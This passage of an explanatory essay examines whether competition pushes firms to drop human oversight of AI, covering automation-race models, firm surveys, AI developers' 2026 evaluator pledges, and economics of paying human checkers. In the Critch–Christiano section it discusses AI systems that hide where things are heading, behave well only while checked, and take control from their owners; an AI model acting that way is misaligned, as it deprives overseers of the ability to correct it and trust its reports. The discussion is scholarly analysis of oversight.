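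| | AI costs €40,000 a job | AI costs €15,000 a job |
|---|---|---|
| No chain automates | €0 | €0 |
| One chain automates alone | +€1.5m for that chain | +€6.5m for that chain |
| One chain alone holds out | −€3m for that chain | −€3m for that chain |
| All seven automate | −€1.5m each | +€3.5m each |

When AI costs €40,000 a job, the chains are in a prisoner's dilemma. At €15,000 they are not, although a lone holdout loses the same €3m in both cases. The dilemma arises only when AI costs between €32,500 and €47,500 a job, which is cheap enough for each chain to gain by adopting it but too expensive for all of them to gain if they all do. If AI costs keep falling, they will drop below this range and the dilemma will disappear.

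Friction makes a loss more likely, because firms pay for integration that they would all have preferred to skip. With the friction in the example, the chains end up worse off than if none had automated whenever AI costs more than €17,500 a job. Without it, the threshold is €32,500. Cheaper AI eventually ends this loss too, but a gap remains between what the chains do and what would be best for them until AI is so cheap that automating every job is best for them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly warn that the closed gap is not harmless, since the workers have then lost their wages, but that loss falls on the public and not on the firms.

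The example's choice of industry also favours the argument. Shop workers may well spend half their wages in shops, but hotel staff spend very little on hotel rooms. If the share were 2%, each job lost would cost the hotels €700 in sales, and without friction they would be in a prisoner's dilemma only if AI cost more than €49,300 to do a job that pays €50,000. Layoffs in one industry do reduce spending in others, and the paper argues that the problem would be worse in a model with many sectors. But then most of the firms harming each other would not be competitors, so the model would no longer describe a race between rivals.

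### Better AI and the Red Queen

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to AI that produces more than a worker does on each task. A firm that automates more than its rivals then also sells more and takes part of their revenue. This gives every firm a reason to automate further, but because they all do, none gains market share. This is the Red Queen effect. The best common rate of automation stays the same, because total spending in the sector depends on workers' incomes and not on how much the firms produce. More productive AI therefore widens the gap between that rate and the rate firms choose.

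The share shift did not change the outcome for the two hotels, because each could only delegate or not, but it does matter when firms choose how much to delegate. Suppose each of the seven chains had sales of €20m before automation, and AI at €15,000 a job gets 10% more done than a person. The model's condition for the firms' best choice then gives about 157 automated jobs instead of 130. Each chain ends up about €340,000 worse off than if none had automated, whereas without the competition for share it would have gained slightly. Customers do better because the extra output lowers prices. According to the paper, its measure of welfare, which is in money terms, understates this benefit.

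In the same analysis, market forces don't fully correct the problem. If layoffs push wages down, automation saves less, but each firm still bears only a small share of the lost sales. Falling wages remove the problem completely only if they reach the cost of AI. New firms entering the market don't help, because each firm then bears an even smaller share of the lost sales.

### Why only a tax closes the gap

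Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income and a tax on profits do not change the gap, because they affect how much money households and firms have but not what a firm gains by automating one more job. Retraining, worker shareholding and agreements among some firms do change firms' choices, but not enough to close the gap.

| Remedy | Effect on the firm's choice | Does it close the gap? |
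|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None: sales rise by a fixed amount, however many jobs the firm automates | No |
| Tax on profits | None: it takes the same share of profit at every rate of automation | No |
| Retraining | Laid-off workers earn and spend more, so each layoff does less damage | Partly |
| Shares for workers | Some of the saving returns to the sector as spending | Partly |
| Agreement among some of the firms | Members count the harm they do to each other | Partly |
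| Tax on each automated task | The firm pays for the harm it does to its rivals | Yes |

The partial remedies do less than one might expect. Giving the workers all the profit would cut automation at each chain only from 130 jobs to about 122. If retraining let workers replace 65% of their wages instead of 30%, the chains would automate slightly more, 135 jobs, but the best common rate would rise from 70 to 105, so the gap between the two would halve from 60 jobs to 30. If five of the seven chains made an agreement and kept it, those five would each automate 90 jobs, while the other two would still automate 130.

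An agreement among all seven firms would work, but the authors give four reasons not to expect one. Each member gains by breaking it. Each firm harms any one rival only a little, so bargaining is hardly worthwhile. Firms can't see how much their rivals have automated. And by the time a breach is discovered, the firm responsible has already paid for the automation and won't undo it.

The tax that works is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, which equals the loss the firm causes its rivals. For the chains this is €15,000 a job, and each then stops at 70 automated jobs. The firms benefit only if they get the money back in a way that doesn't depend on how much they automate. Otherwise each pays €1.05m in tax and ends up worse off than in the untaxed race. So if the government planned to spend the revenue on retraining, even firms in this trap could sensibly vote against the tax that would free them.

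The result that only a tax on automation works holds only under the model's assumptions that firms can't observe or bind each other and that part of the workers' lost income never returns to the sector. The paper accepts that in an economy without frictions, the interest rate would fall until other people's spending or investment made up for what the laid-off workers no longer spend, and a tax would have nothing to correct. It argues that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero or when laid-off workers can't borrow. A tax in one country could drive automation abroad. Once AI does nearly all the work, the paper recommends a basic income paid for by a profit tax, because there is no excess automation left to discourage.

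They describe this as a vulnerability, not something already under way. If it were under way, profits would be falling alongside mass layoffs, and layoffs have not happened on that scale.

### Does a rival's choice really make no difference?

Automating is dominant in this model because a rival's layoffs cost a firm the same amount whether or not it automates too. Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) drops that assumption. Its firms can use AI to support a team or to replace part of it. A full team earns more from each extra customer, because people can adapt the service, check it and answer for it. But the firm has to pay the team even when orders are slow, whereas AI costs money only when the firm uses it. When other firms lay off staff, there are fewer customers, and below some number of customers the team no longer earns enough to cover its cost.

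A design studio in a prosperous town might therefore keep its designers as long as the businesses around it keep their staff, and replace them once those businesses have replaced theirs. Like the hotels' choice, this can be described as a game, but it is an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, firms keep their teams when AI can do only a little or a moderate amount of the work unattended. When AI can do more, either keeping teams or automating can last, and when it can do more still, every firm automates whatever the others do. Banerjee and Wang place the result of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas among the cases where lost payrolls affect demand too weakly to change a firm's choice.

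The illustration uses American revenue and payroll figures for professional services, but it is not a test. It does show that the claim that automation is a dominant strategy is as much an assumption about how customers behave as a finding about competition. The claim may hold for data entry but not for architects, whose clients pay for someone who will take responsibility for the building.

### From lost customers to lost oversight

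The loss in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is customers' spending. The model doesn't include human oversight, so a bank that stops checking its lending but keeps all its staff does no harm in it.

Losses from weaker oversight probably don't fall on firms in the same way as lost sales, so the same mathematics may not apply. Retail chains automate too much because each bears only a seventh of the lost sales. Suppose instead that automating a job leads to €17,500 of uncaught mistakes, and that the chain responsible bears 90% of that cost. It then automates 77 jobs, slightly more than the 70 that would be best for all. If it bears the whole cost, it stops at 70.

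*The Capability Transfer* (2026), an extension of the layoff model, supports the same conclusion. It adds the human capability that erodes as firms automate, and finds that this loss falls on the firm that caused it. Economists call this an agency problem, because managers may neglect a cost that the firm's owners will pay. Better incentives for managers could fix it without any deal among competitors. The lost spending of laid-off workers still hurts rivals, so the tax on automation stays the same.

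Extending the layoff result to oversight would require showing that one firm's loss of oversight harms other firms by more than the firm itself gains. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a possible form of this harm. It treats a society's capacity to check AI output as a public good, which everyone benefits from but nobody has enough reason to maintain. If most banks stop employing people who can judge a loan, the remaining banks and the regulator will struggle to hire any. The idea is plausible, but the model assumes it, and nobody has measured how much one firm's cutbacks weaken oversight at another.

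Critch's boards point to another way, which doesn't need this kind of harm. If each chain bears the entire €17,500 itself, and AI again gets 10% more done than a person, on sales of €20m, the chance to take business from the other six leads each chain to automate about 103 jobs instead of 70. Each gives up oversight that was worth more to it than the savings, in order to gain market share, but the others do the same and cancel the gain. This is the more promising form of the argument when applied to oversight. It depends on two amounts that a firm could in principle estimate: how much business it loses by waiting for a person to approve a decision, and how much that person's approval is worth.

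## The view that firms would keep people in charge if rivals did

In Critch's story, the first board to drop its check-ins wins business from the others and isn't harmed by going first. In practice, going first often does harm a firm. If the harm is large enough, firms are in an assurance game, where each would keep people in charge as long as its rivals did. The case for this view therefore depends on harms that affect the first firm to remove human oversight but largely spare the last.

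### What it costs to go first

Suppose a bank lets software refuse mortgages without human review, and the software wrongly turns down a couple who then lose the house they had agreed to buy. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful bank would have done, and other banks' practice is evidence of that. The couple's lawyer can simply point to that practice if the other banks all have a loan officer read each refusal, but has to persuade the court that the whole industry is careless if none of them does. In English medical cases, the 1957 *Bolam* test goes further and generally protects a doctor who followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts.

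Courts sometimes find a firm negligent even when it followed its industry's usual practice. In the American case of the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The same reasoning can hurt the last firm to automate. Once software catches dangerous drug combinations more reliably than pharmacists do, a pharmacy chain that relies on its pharmacists alone could be held liable on similar grounds.

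Insurers make it more expensive to go first because they set premiums from past claims. When one hotel group lets software sign its supply contracts, insurers don't know how often such software signs a ruinous one, so they charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse to cover the loss. After fifty groups have done it for three years, insurers have the claims data they need and can drop the surcharge.

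Customers punish the first firm to automate only while they can go to a rival that hasn't. If only one private clinic stops having doctors read its scans, it will lose patients to clinics where doctors still do. If every clinic stops, patients may be just as unhappy, but they have no reason to switch.

A harm that strikes a whole industry once has the same effect. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a race in which whichever state builds superintelligence first may lose control of it and destroy both sides. A state that builds alone creates that danger, but a state whose rival is building anyway adds nothing to it by joining in. If the danger is great enough, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. Hotels would face a milder version if their city capped room rates after the first scandal over software charging stranded families €600. If the cap costs every hotel 4,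 the first hotel to delegate pricing brings that loss on itself, but a hotel whose rival has already provoked the cap saves nothing by holding back.

All of these costs work like b, the penalty for delegating alone in the two-hotel model. Their size is mostly guesswork and surely differs between decisions. They could be large for mortgages and medical scans, but they are close to zero for packing tape, since no customer, insurer or judge cares who ordered it.

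### How sure a firm must be of its rivals

In the hotels' assurance game, delegating earns a hotel 8 whatever its rival does, while keeping its manager in charge earns 10 or 6. If it thinks there is a chance p that the rival will hold back, it can expect

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

from keeping its manager in charge. That is more than 8 only when p is above one half. A hotel that gives its rival a 60% chance of holding back expects 8.4 and holds back too, and at 40% it expects 7.6 and delegates.

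The threshold depends on how the cost of being last compares with the cost of being first. Being last costs a hotel g + m, the own gain plus the share shift. Being first costs it b − (g + m). A hotel should therefore keep people deciding only if

p > (g + m)/b

With g = −1, m = 3 and b = 4, this is 2/4. Both numbers can change. As software improves, the slow hotel loses more guests, and the public may stop being shocked by automatic prices.

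| | g + m | b | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2 | 4 | More than 50% |
| Better software raises m to 4 | 3 | 4 | More than 75% |
| Fading blame cuts b to 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | More than 80% |
| Both changes | 3 | 2.5 | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the hotels are in a prisoner's dilemma even though their managers are worth as much to them as before. So an industry could hold back from automating for years, for reasons the assurance view describes correctly, and still end up in the same position as Critch's boards.

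Doubt can also lead two hotels to delegate when both want restraint. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and each owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the other answers to a large chain that will delegate regardless. Each then sees at most a 70% chance of restraint, so both delegate, even if neither is tied to a chain.

Holding back becomes riskier as the number of rivals grows. Suppose there are ten hotels, and a single one that delegates is enough to cost each holdout the full 4 and to make delegation respectable. A hotel that holds back then needs all nine rivals to do the same. If it thinks each will do so independently with probability q, it needs q⁹ to exceed one half, so q must be at least 93%. At 90% each, the chance that all nine hold back is only 39%, and the hotel expects 7.5 from holding back too.

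That calculation makes two assumptions that raise the threshold. The first is that rivals choose independently. Hotels that all follow the same trade association may move together, and if they always did, 50% would again be enough. The second is that a single defector causes the whole loss and removes the whole penalty. If each rival that delegates instead causes only a ninth of the loss and removes only a ninth of the penalty, the threshold stays at 50% however many rivals there are. The second assumption may suit a booking site that lists the cheapest room first, because one hotel that reprices every minute can take the late bookings from all the others. Clinics look more like the case where the loss grows with each rival that delegates.

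*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that when states are in a stag hunt, the hard part of a treaty is verification. Firms have the same problem. A hotel can guess that software sets a competitor's rates if they change at three in the morning, but a bank can't see whether a person at another bank read a loan application before it was refused. Rivals can't observe many of the decisions where b is large.

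### What firms did when they learned about their rivals

An experiment in Italy by Cullen and colleagues gives some idea of how far firms' beliefs about their rivals affect their own plans. It used a 2025 survey of non-financial firms with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 of the 3,983 firms that took part answered the relevant questions. The researchers told a random half of the firms how many of their competitors used robots or AI, a figure calculated for each sector and company size from the previous year's answers. All the firms then said what they expected similar companies to be using by 2027 and what they planned to use themselves.

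Among firms that did not see the figure, 93% underestimated their competitors by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average gap was 24.6 points. Seeing the figure raised the share of competitors that firms expected to be using these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. Its effect on their own plans differed by technology:

| Firm plans to use by 2027 | Without the figure | Change after seeing it | Statistically significant? |
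|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points | Yes |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points | No |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points | No |

Firms may still respond to rivals' use of AI, since the estimates are rough enough to be compatible with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. The firms also read a single figure that covered robots and AI together, so managers could not tell which of the two their competitors had bought. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI use had less room to increase because about half the firms already planned to use it, and that firms feel less urgency when a rival is experimenting with AI than when it has working robots.

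The result for robots looks like what the assurance view predicts, but one problem with that reading is that firms may have learned from their rivals rather than feared them. If fear were the main cause, the effect should be larger where competition is fiercer. Instead, it was slightly larger in concentrated markets, though the difference could easily be chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part.

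The other difficulty is that firms' response to their rivals, though strong, is on average too weak to produce two stable outcomes. For each extra percentage point of competitors that a firm expects to adopt robots, its own chance of planning to use them rises by 0.7 points. If a subsidy led ten firms in a hundred to buy robots, seven others would follow, then five, then three or four, and adoption would level off at about a third of firms. An industry can move from one stable outcome to another only if, over some range, every ten adopters lead more than ten others to adopt. The average may hide a range where the response is that strong, perhaps among close rivals in one town, but the estimate gives no evidence of one.

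Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran the European follow-up at the end of 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, this time using figures on AI alone. On average, firms had underestimated AI investment at similar companies in their own country by 14 points. Those that saw the real figures planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, against 8.3% among the rest. They reacted to the figures for companies at home but hardly at all to those for companies in Germany, France and Italy, which they also saw.

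This is somewhat better evidence of rivalry than the Italian experiment. Firms reacted about twice as strongly to domestic companies in less concentrated markets as in more concentrated ones, and smaller firms reacted more strongly than larger ones, although Baumann and colleagues warn that some of these estimates are unreliable. Learning could also explain why firms react differently to domestic and foreign companies, since a Portuguese builder may think that what works for other Portuguese builders will work for him.

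According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, firms that overestimated their rivals left their own plans unchanged, which counts against the assurance view. But the paper itself reports that planned AI investment fell among firms that had overestimated companies in their own country. Only a small minority of firms had done so, and the claim is based on the slope of a line fitted across all firms, so it is weak evidence at most.

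Firms don't always carry out their plans, but Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year after telling them about AI's productivity gains or its spread in their industry. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. None of the three experiments told firms that their competitors were keeping people in charge of a decision, though this information should matter most if firms are in an assurance game.

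### Chief executives on falling behind

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with Oxford Economics between February and April 2025. According to IBM, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understand what value these bring. IBM's *2025 CEO study* (2025) reports that 62% of chief executives in Britain and Ireland said the same, and that 66% there felt they had to take more risks than rivals to stay ahead.

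The statement behind the 64% covers technology in general, including software that leaves every decision with people, though people often quote the figure as a finding about AI. The statement also combines fear of rivals with buying before understanding, so it is hard to tell how an executive who feels only the fear would have answered. IBM sells AI and advice on using it, so it benefits from a finding that companies dare not wait. But IBM also reported from the same survey that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return.

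Even if 64% of executives did adopt AI out of fear, this wouldn't favour the assurance game over the other two, since firms have reason to fear being last in all three. Another answer is slightly more informative, as only 37% said that when adopting technology it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". Executives who fear being last but see little merit in rushing are the sort who would hold back if their rivals did. But the statement did not mention rivals, and most people would hesitate to tell a pollster that they prefer to be wrong.

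A newer survey covers oversight more directly but rivals less. IBM (2026) asked 2,000 senior technology executives about AI in their companies. Of these, 80% reported that the chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, 77% said that adoption was already outpacing governance, and 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Technology executives have their own reasons to complain about projects they don't control. If they are right, oversight is shrinking as companies carry out their chief executives' orders, but it's unclear whether the chief executives are responding to competitors or acting on their hopes for the technology.

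### What AI developers promised each other in 2026

AI companies have publicly tried conditional restraint, which ordinary firms rarely do. Anthropic had unilaterally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It weakened that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in an assurance game would pause if its rivals paused, even if they were level with it. Anthropic's condition instead concerns how much a pause would set it back, and its retreat from the older pledge fits the view that restraint is too damaging for a firm to sustain when its rivals don't join in.

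In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace at which models improve, and the company committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Later that month six firms signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One company moved first, at some risk to itself, and others followed within weeks, as firms would if they had only been waiting for each other.

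The companies scaled back their promises when they began to carry them out. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

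On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, checking among other things whether models have tried to subvert its safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of its alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get nowhere near the access Altman promised. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, they can speak to only some staff, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House document and did not mention Altman's pledge.

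In an assurance game, a company that believes its rival will keep a promise has no reason to dilute its own. OpenAI and Anthropic may have diluted theirs because they don't trust each other's promises, or because each would prefer to be watched less closely than its rival, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Employee-level access may also have been harder to arrange than a post on X suggested. It is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right, and harder still to check whether the companies are keeping the promise to slow down, which would require a far greater sacrifice. Anthropic released a new model in early October and OpenAI released two more by late November, but companies can keep releasing finished models while they develop the next ones more slowly.

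AI developers are only loosely comparable to ordinary firms. They compete to build AI, and an outside evaluator studying a model has a different job from a manager approving a business decision. There are only a handful of leading developers, journalists follow each of them closely, and several of their chief executives say the technology could be catastrophic. A hotel owner has none of these reasons to hold back. She also has a legal reason not to talk to the hotel across the street about how it sets prices, and critics called even the developers' informal agreement a cartel.

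One step by OpenAI does address the problem the hotels and the banks share, that they can't see what their rivals are doing. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time, called on other developers to do the same, and proposed the measure as a way to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the other developers published theirs, each could check whether its rivals were slowing down instead of taking their word for it, provided nobody left their best model out of the figures.

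## The view that competition is not what costs firms their control

Critch's story and the assurance view both blame rivals when a firm gives up human oversight, and there are two separate objections to this. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who write on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that AI that really served a firm's owners would not take control away from them, so a firm that loses control has a faulty AI. Economists have since argued that people stop checking reliable software even when no competitor is pressing them. If either objection is right, competition explains less of the loss of control, though the two differ a good deal in how much less.

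### What a faithful chief executive would do

Critch's production web story ends with automated companies using up what people need to live while their boards look on. In the comments, Christiano accepted that rivalry would make firms produce and save a great deal. But he argued that a firm run entirely for its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and run as efficiently as it could. Unlike the firms in the story, it would hand over the proceeds whenever the shareholders asked. If food ran short, it would put as much effort into securing food as other firms put into building factories. He asked Critch at which step such a firm would stop benefiting its owners, and why.

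Christiano also asked why the automated chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board had already told it to act without check-ins. Christiano thought this showed how badly the system served the board. If a family tells its vineyard manager to stop ringing about every purchase, and he sells the vineyard and keeps the money, the family has been careless, but most people would call the manager a thief. Nobody would blame competition from the vineyard next door. In Christiano's view, an AI that behaves well only while people can check it, and knows that its actions will kill them, is a central example of what alignment research (work on making AI pursue what people want) is meant to prevent.

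Shulman added that governments would step in. The United States then had a yearly output of more than $20 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, and great powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than human survival. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of governments could agree to slow down and still stay ahead of smaller players. He conceded that this might change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers.

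But Shulman also wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. That view, in which competition puts faulty AI in a position to do the damage, is closer to Critch's than the rest of the exchange suggests.

### The price of caring about people

The two sides also disagreed about how much a firm loses by caring about anything except growth. Christiano gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of income and spends the rest on keeping people safe and comfortable, while the average owner saves and reinvests 99%. He said that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the first owner's share of the world would have fallen by about half.

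The owner's share falls by less than this. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the owner's wealth grows by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,890-fold, while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The owner therefore keeps about 69% of the original share, and the 5% of income that the owner spends is about 340 times the owner's whole original income. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the share halved.

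The correction helps Christiano, but his argument depends on the gap between the two savings rates being small:

| Owner saves | Owner's wealth grows | Part of the original share that the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,890-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,710-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Christiano thought the gap would be small because a rich economy can look after everyone with a tiny part of its income. That seems right for food and housing. However, the example is about owners who reinvest a little less, whereas a firm that decides slowly can lose customers however much it reinvests. A hotel that waits until morning to approve a room rate loses tonight's guests to the hotel across the street. The two-hotel model represents this loss as the share shift m, and we can't infer its size from compound growth.

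### What the exchange left open

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that nobody will build a perfectly faithful system. Since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, systems that are very slightly off can end up very far off, with each board approving each small step. Christiano agreed to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he said that the systems in the story know of something much better for their owners and don't do it, which isn't a small deviation.

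Critch and Christiano never settled what gives careless firms their advantage. Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares only about efficiency, and its companies pull ahead by margins too small for either government to react to, until the other culture copies them. Christiano asked why people who care about human flourishing couldn't invest just as well. Critch suggested that efficiency-minded companies cooperate more easily because their aims are simple and shared. Christiano found this implausible, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold it. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he planned to address the main confusions in a new post.

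Another reader asked why faithful AI chief executives wouldn't arrange the slowdown by warning their boards and then approaching other companies. Critch and Christiano agreed that software can serve its owner well without being good at bargaining, and Critch had also mentioned antitrust law. But software that can run a multinational could presumably draft a proposal to a regulator, so the reader's objection weakens the story unless regulators refuse to listen.

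Another reader pointed out that serving a company isn't the same as serving its shareholders. Someone who owns shares in two rival firms may gain nothing when one ruins the other, and a shareholder who lives beside a factory her company owns may be poisoned by it. This supports Critch's argument, because an AI could do exactly what a company asks and still leave its owners worse off.

Christiano and Shulman's argument about extinction is stronger than Critch's, because his requires that a great many AI systems not object as their owners die.

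That doesn't settle the question for ordinary firms. Their boards can lose oversight they valued, as Critch described, even if their AI follows every instruction.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally separates failures of control from failures of cooperation. In its model, each person hands decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play a game against each other. Each outcome has one set of payoffs that the agents pursue and another that the people receive. Control fails when an agent doesn't act in line with its own person's wishes. Cooperation fails when the agents work badly together, even if each does what its person wants.

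In their example, two driverless cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car alone on its road scores 6 for the motorway or 2 for the seafront. If both cars choose the same road, each scores 3 for the motorway or 0 for the seafront. If a passenger wants the sea view and the car takes the motorway, control has failed. But suppose each car's scores match its passenger's preferences exactly. The motorway is then the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3 each. This is a failure of cooperation, because they would have scored 6 and 2, an average of 4, if they had split up.

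Sourbut and colleagues divide both failures again, according to whether the trouble is what the agents want or how competent they are. With hotels, the four cases look like this:

| | Wrong or conflicting aims | Lack of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The software fills rooms, but the hotel wants profit | The software seeks profit but misjudges demand |
| Cooperation | Each hotel's software gains by taking the other's guests | Both hotels would gain from a deal, but their software can't reach one |

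They measure how well an agent's aims match its person's by putting both sets of payoffs on a common scale and subtracting half the distance between them from 1, so scores run from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. They argue that good outcomes generally require solving all four problems, so faithful AI alone isn't enough.

The two hotels show why Critch and Christiano could both be right. In the game with no dilemma, the own gain g was 2 and each hotel earned 11 once both had delegated. Suppose the software has a fault that costs each hotel 3 a year because it fills rooms too cheaply. This lowers g to −1 and puts the hotels in the same prisoner's dilemma as before, earning 8 each. Repairing the software would return each hotel to 11, and an enforced agreement to keep their managers would give each 10. If slow hotels lost no guests to fast ones, neither would have used the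 faulty software at all. Because the loss requires both the fault and the rivalry, each side has identified a real cause and a remedy that would work.

The formal model can't show which cure is more practical, because it assumes that each person has already delegated fully. It therefore leaves out the decision to delegate, which Critch's boards regret.

### Why reliable AI is hard to watch

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School make an argument that does not involve rivals. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), they study a firm that pays someone to oversee its AI and find that the better the AI becomes, the more it costs to keep that person paying attention.

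Suppose a bank's AI decides on loans and an employee is supposed to check each decision. She would pay €2 to avoid reading a file carefully, but if she reads it she catches any mistake. The bank can't see whether she reads the file or just clicks "approve", but it eventually learns whether the decision was right. So it pays her a bonus R for every right decision, on top of her wage.

If the AI is wrong with probability p, clicking without reading still earns her the bonus 1 − p of the time. Reading adds only pR to what she can expect, so she reads only if

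pR ≥ 2, which means R ≥ 2/p

Suppose each mistake that nobody catches costs the bank €10,000:

| AI is wrong in | Bonus needed per file | Mistakes avoided per file | Bank's gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of files | €20 | €1,000 | +€980 |
| 5% | €40 | €500 | +€460 |
| 1% | €200 | €100 | −€100 |
| 0.1% | €2,000 | €10 | −€1,990 |

When errors fall below about 1.4%, the bonus costs the bank more than checking saves. Yet even in the last row, reading a file takes effort worth €2 and prevents €10 of losses. The bank gives up the check because it can't reward her for reading without also paying her for everything the AI got right by itself. It could recover some of the bonus by cutting her basic wage, but not below zero.

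Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three reasonable responses for firms: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The first and third keep people involved, but a firm with fast rivals may find both too expensive. Competition can therefore push a firm to rely on the AI alone, even when oversight is hard for reasons unrelated to competition.

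People may also misjudge how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such mistakes affect people's effort, and whether a better AI then improves what people and AI achieve together. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* raises the same worry about drivers, who may stop checking their mirrors, and investors, who may stop looking into alternatives.

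### Paying for attention more cheaply

Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule that depends only on whether the final answers are right, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, falls. With a fixed bonus per right answer, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so an AI with a hundredth of the errors makes attention about a hundred times as expensive. The cost may grow more slowly under more elaborate rules, for which the paper proves only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, if workers don't mind risk. That minimum triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

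Instead of paying for right answers, a bank could pay the checker only when she corrects a real mistake. At an error rate of 1%, she would need €200 per correction, which averages €2 a file. But the bank would have to tell real corrections from false alarms, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. And at an error rate of 0.1%, a checker who reads thirty files a day would wait nearly seven working weeks between payments, on average.

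Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes instead. Suppose the bank inserts a deliberate error into 5% of the files and pays €40 for each one the checker catches. Reading then earns her €2 a file on average, which compensates her for the effort however reliable the AI is. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-rays that baggage screeners watch. The bank must prepare the planted files, keep them from reaching customers and disguise them well enough that she can't spot them without reading. Yin and colleagues report savings of about 70% and 80% of the budget on two data-labelling tasks, but they assumed how workers respond to pay instead of observing it, so it is still uncertain whether real checkers would stay alert.

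### Would a firm with no rivals also stop checking?

One way to find out how much competition matters is to imagine the same firm without competitors (the monopolist test). In the two-hotel model, a monopolist has no share shift or spillover to consider, so it delegates only if its own gain is positive. If a monopolist would also have stopped checking, competition isn't needed to explain why a firm with rivals did.

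Without rivals, the bank in the example stops checking when errors fall below 1.4%. Now add rivals that answer loan applications at once. Suppose checking takes a day, one applicant in ten won't wait, and a loan earns the bank €6,000. Checking then costs an extra €600 a file in lost business, and the bank stops much earlier. Planted errors make the difference larger:

| How the bank pays the checker | With no rivals, it stops checking below | With instant rivals, it stops checking below |
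|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each right decision | 1.4% errors | 6.3% errors |
| Bonus for each planted error caught | 0.02% errors | 6.0% errors |

When firms use ordinary bonuses to reward checking, competition makes them stop checking sooner, but they would have stopped anyway once the AI had improved further. With planted errors, a monopolist would keep checking until the AI was about 300 times more reliable than it is when a bank with rivals stops. Competition therefore accounts for more of the lost oversight as firms get better at paying for attention.

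The example also contains two different games, depending on the error rate. If errors are at 5% and two rival banks both drop their checks, neither gains customers and each is €460 a file worse off, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 1%, each is €100 a file better off, so there is no dilemma. The invented figure of €600 matters a great deal here, and it would be close to zero for a two-year supply contract.

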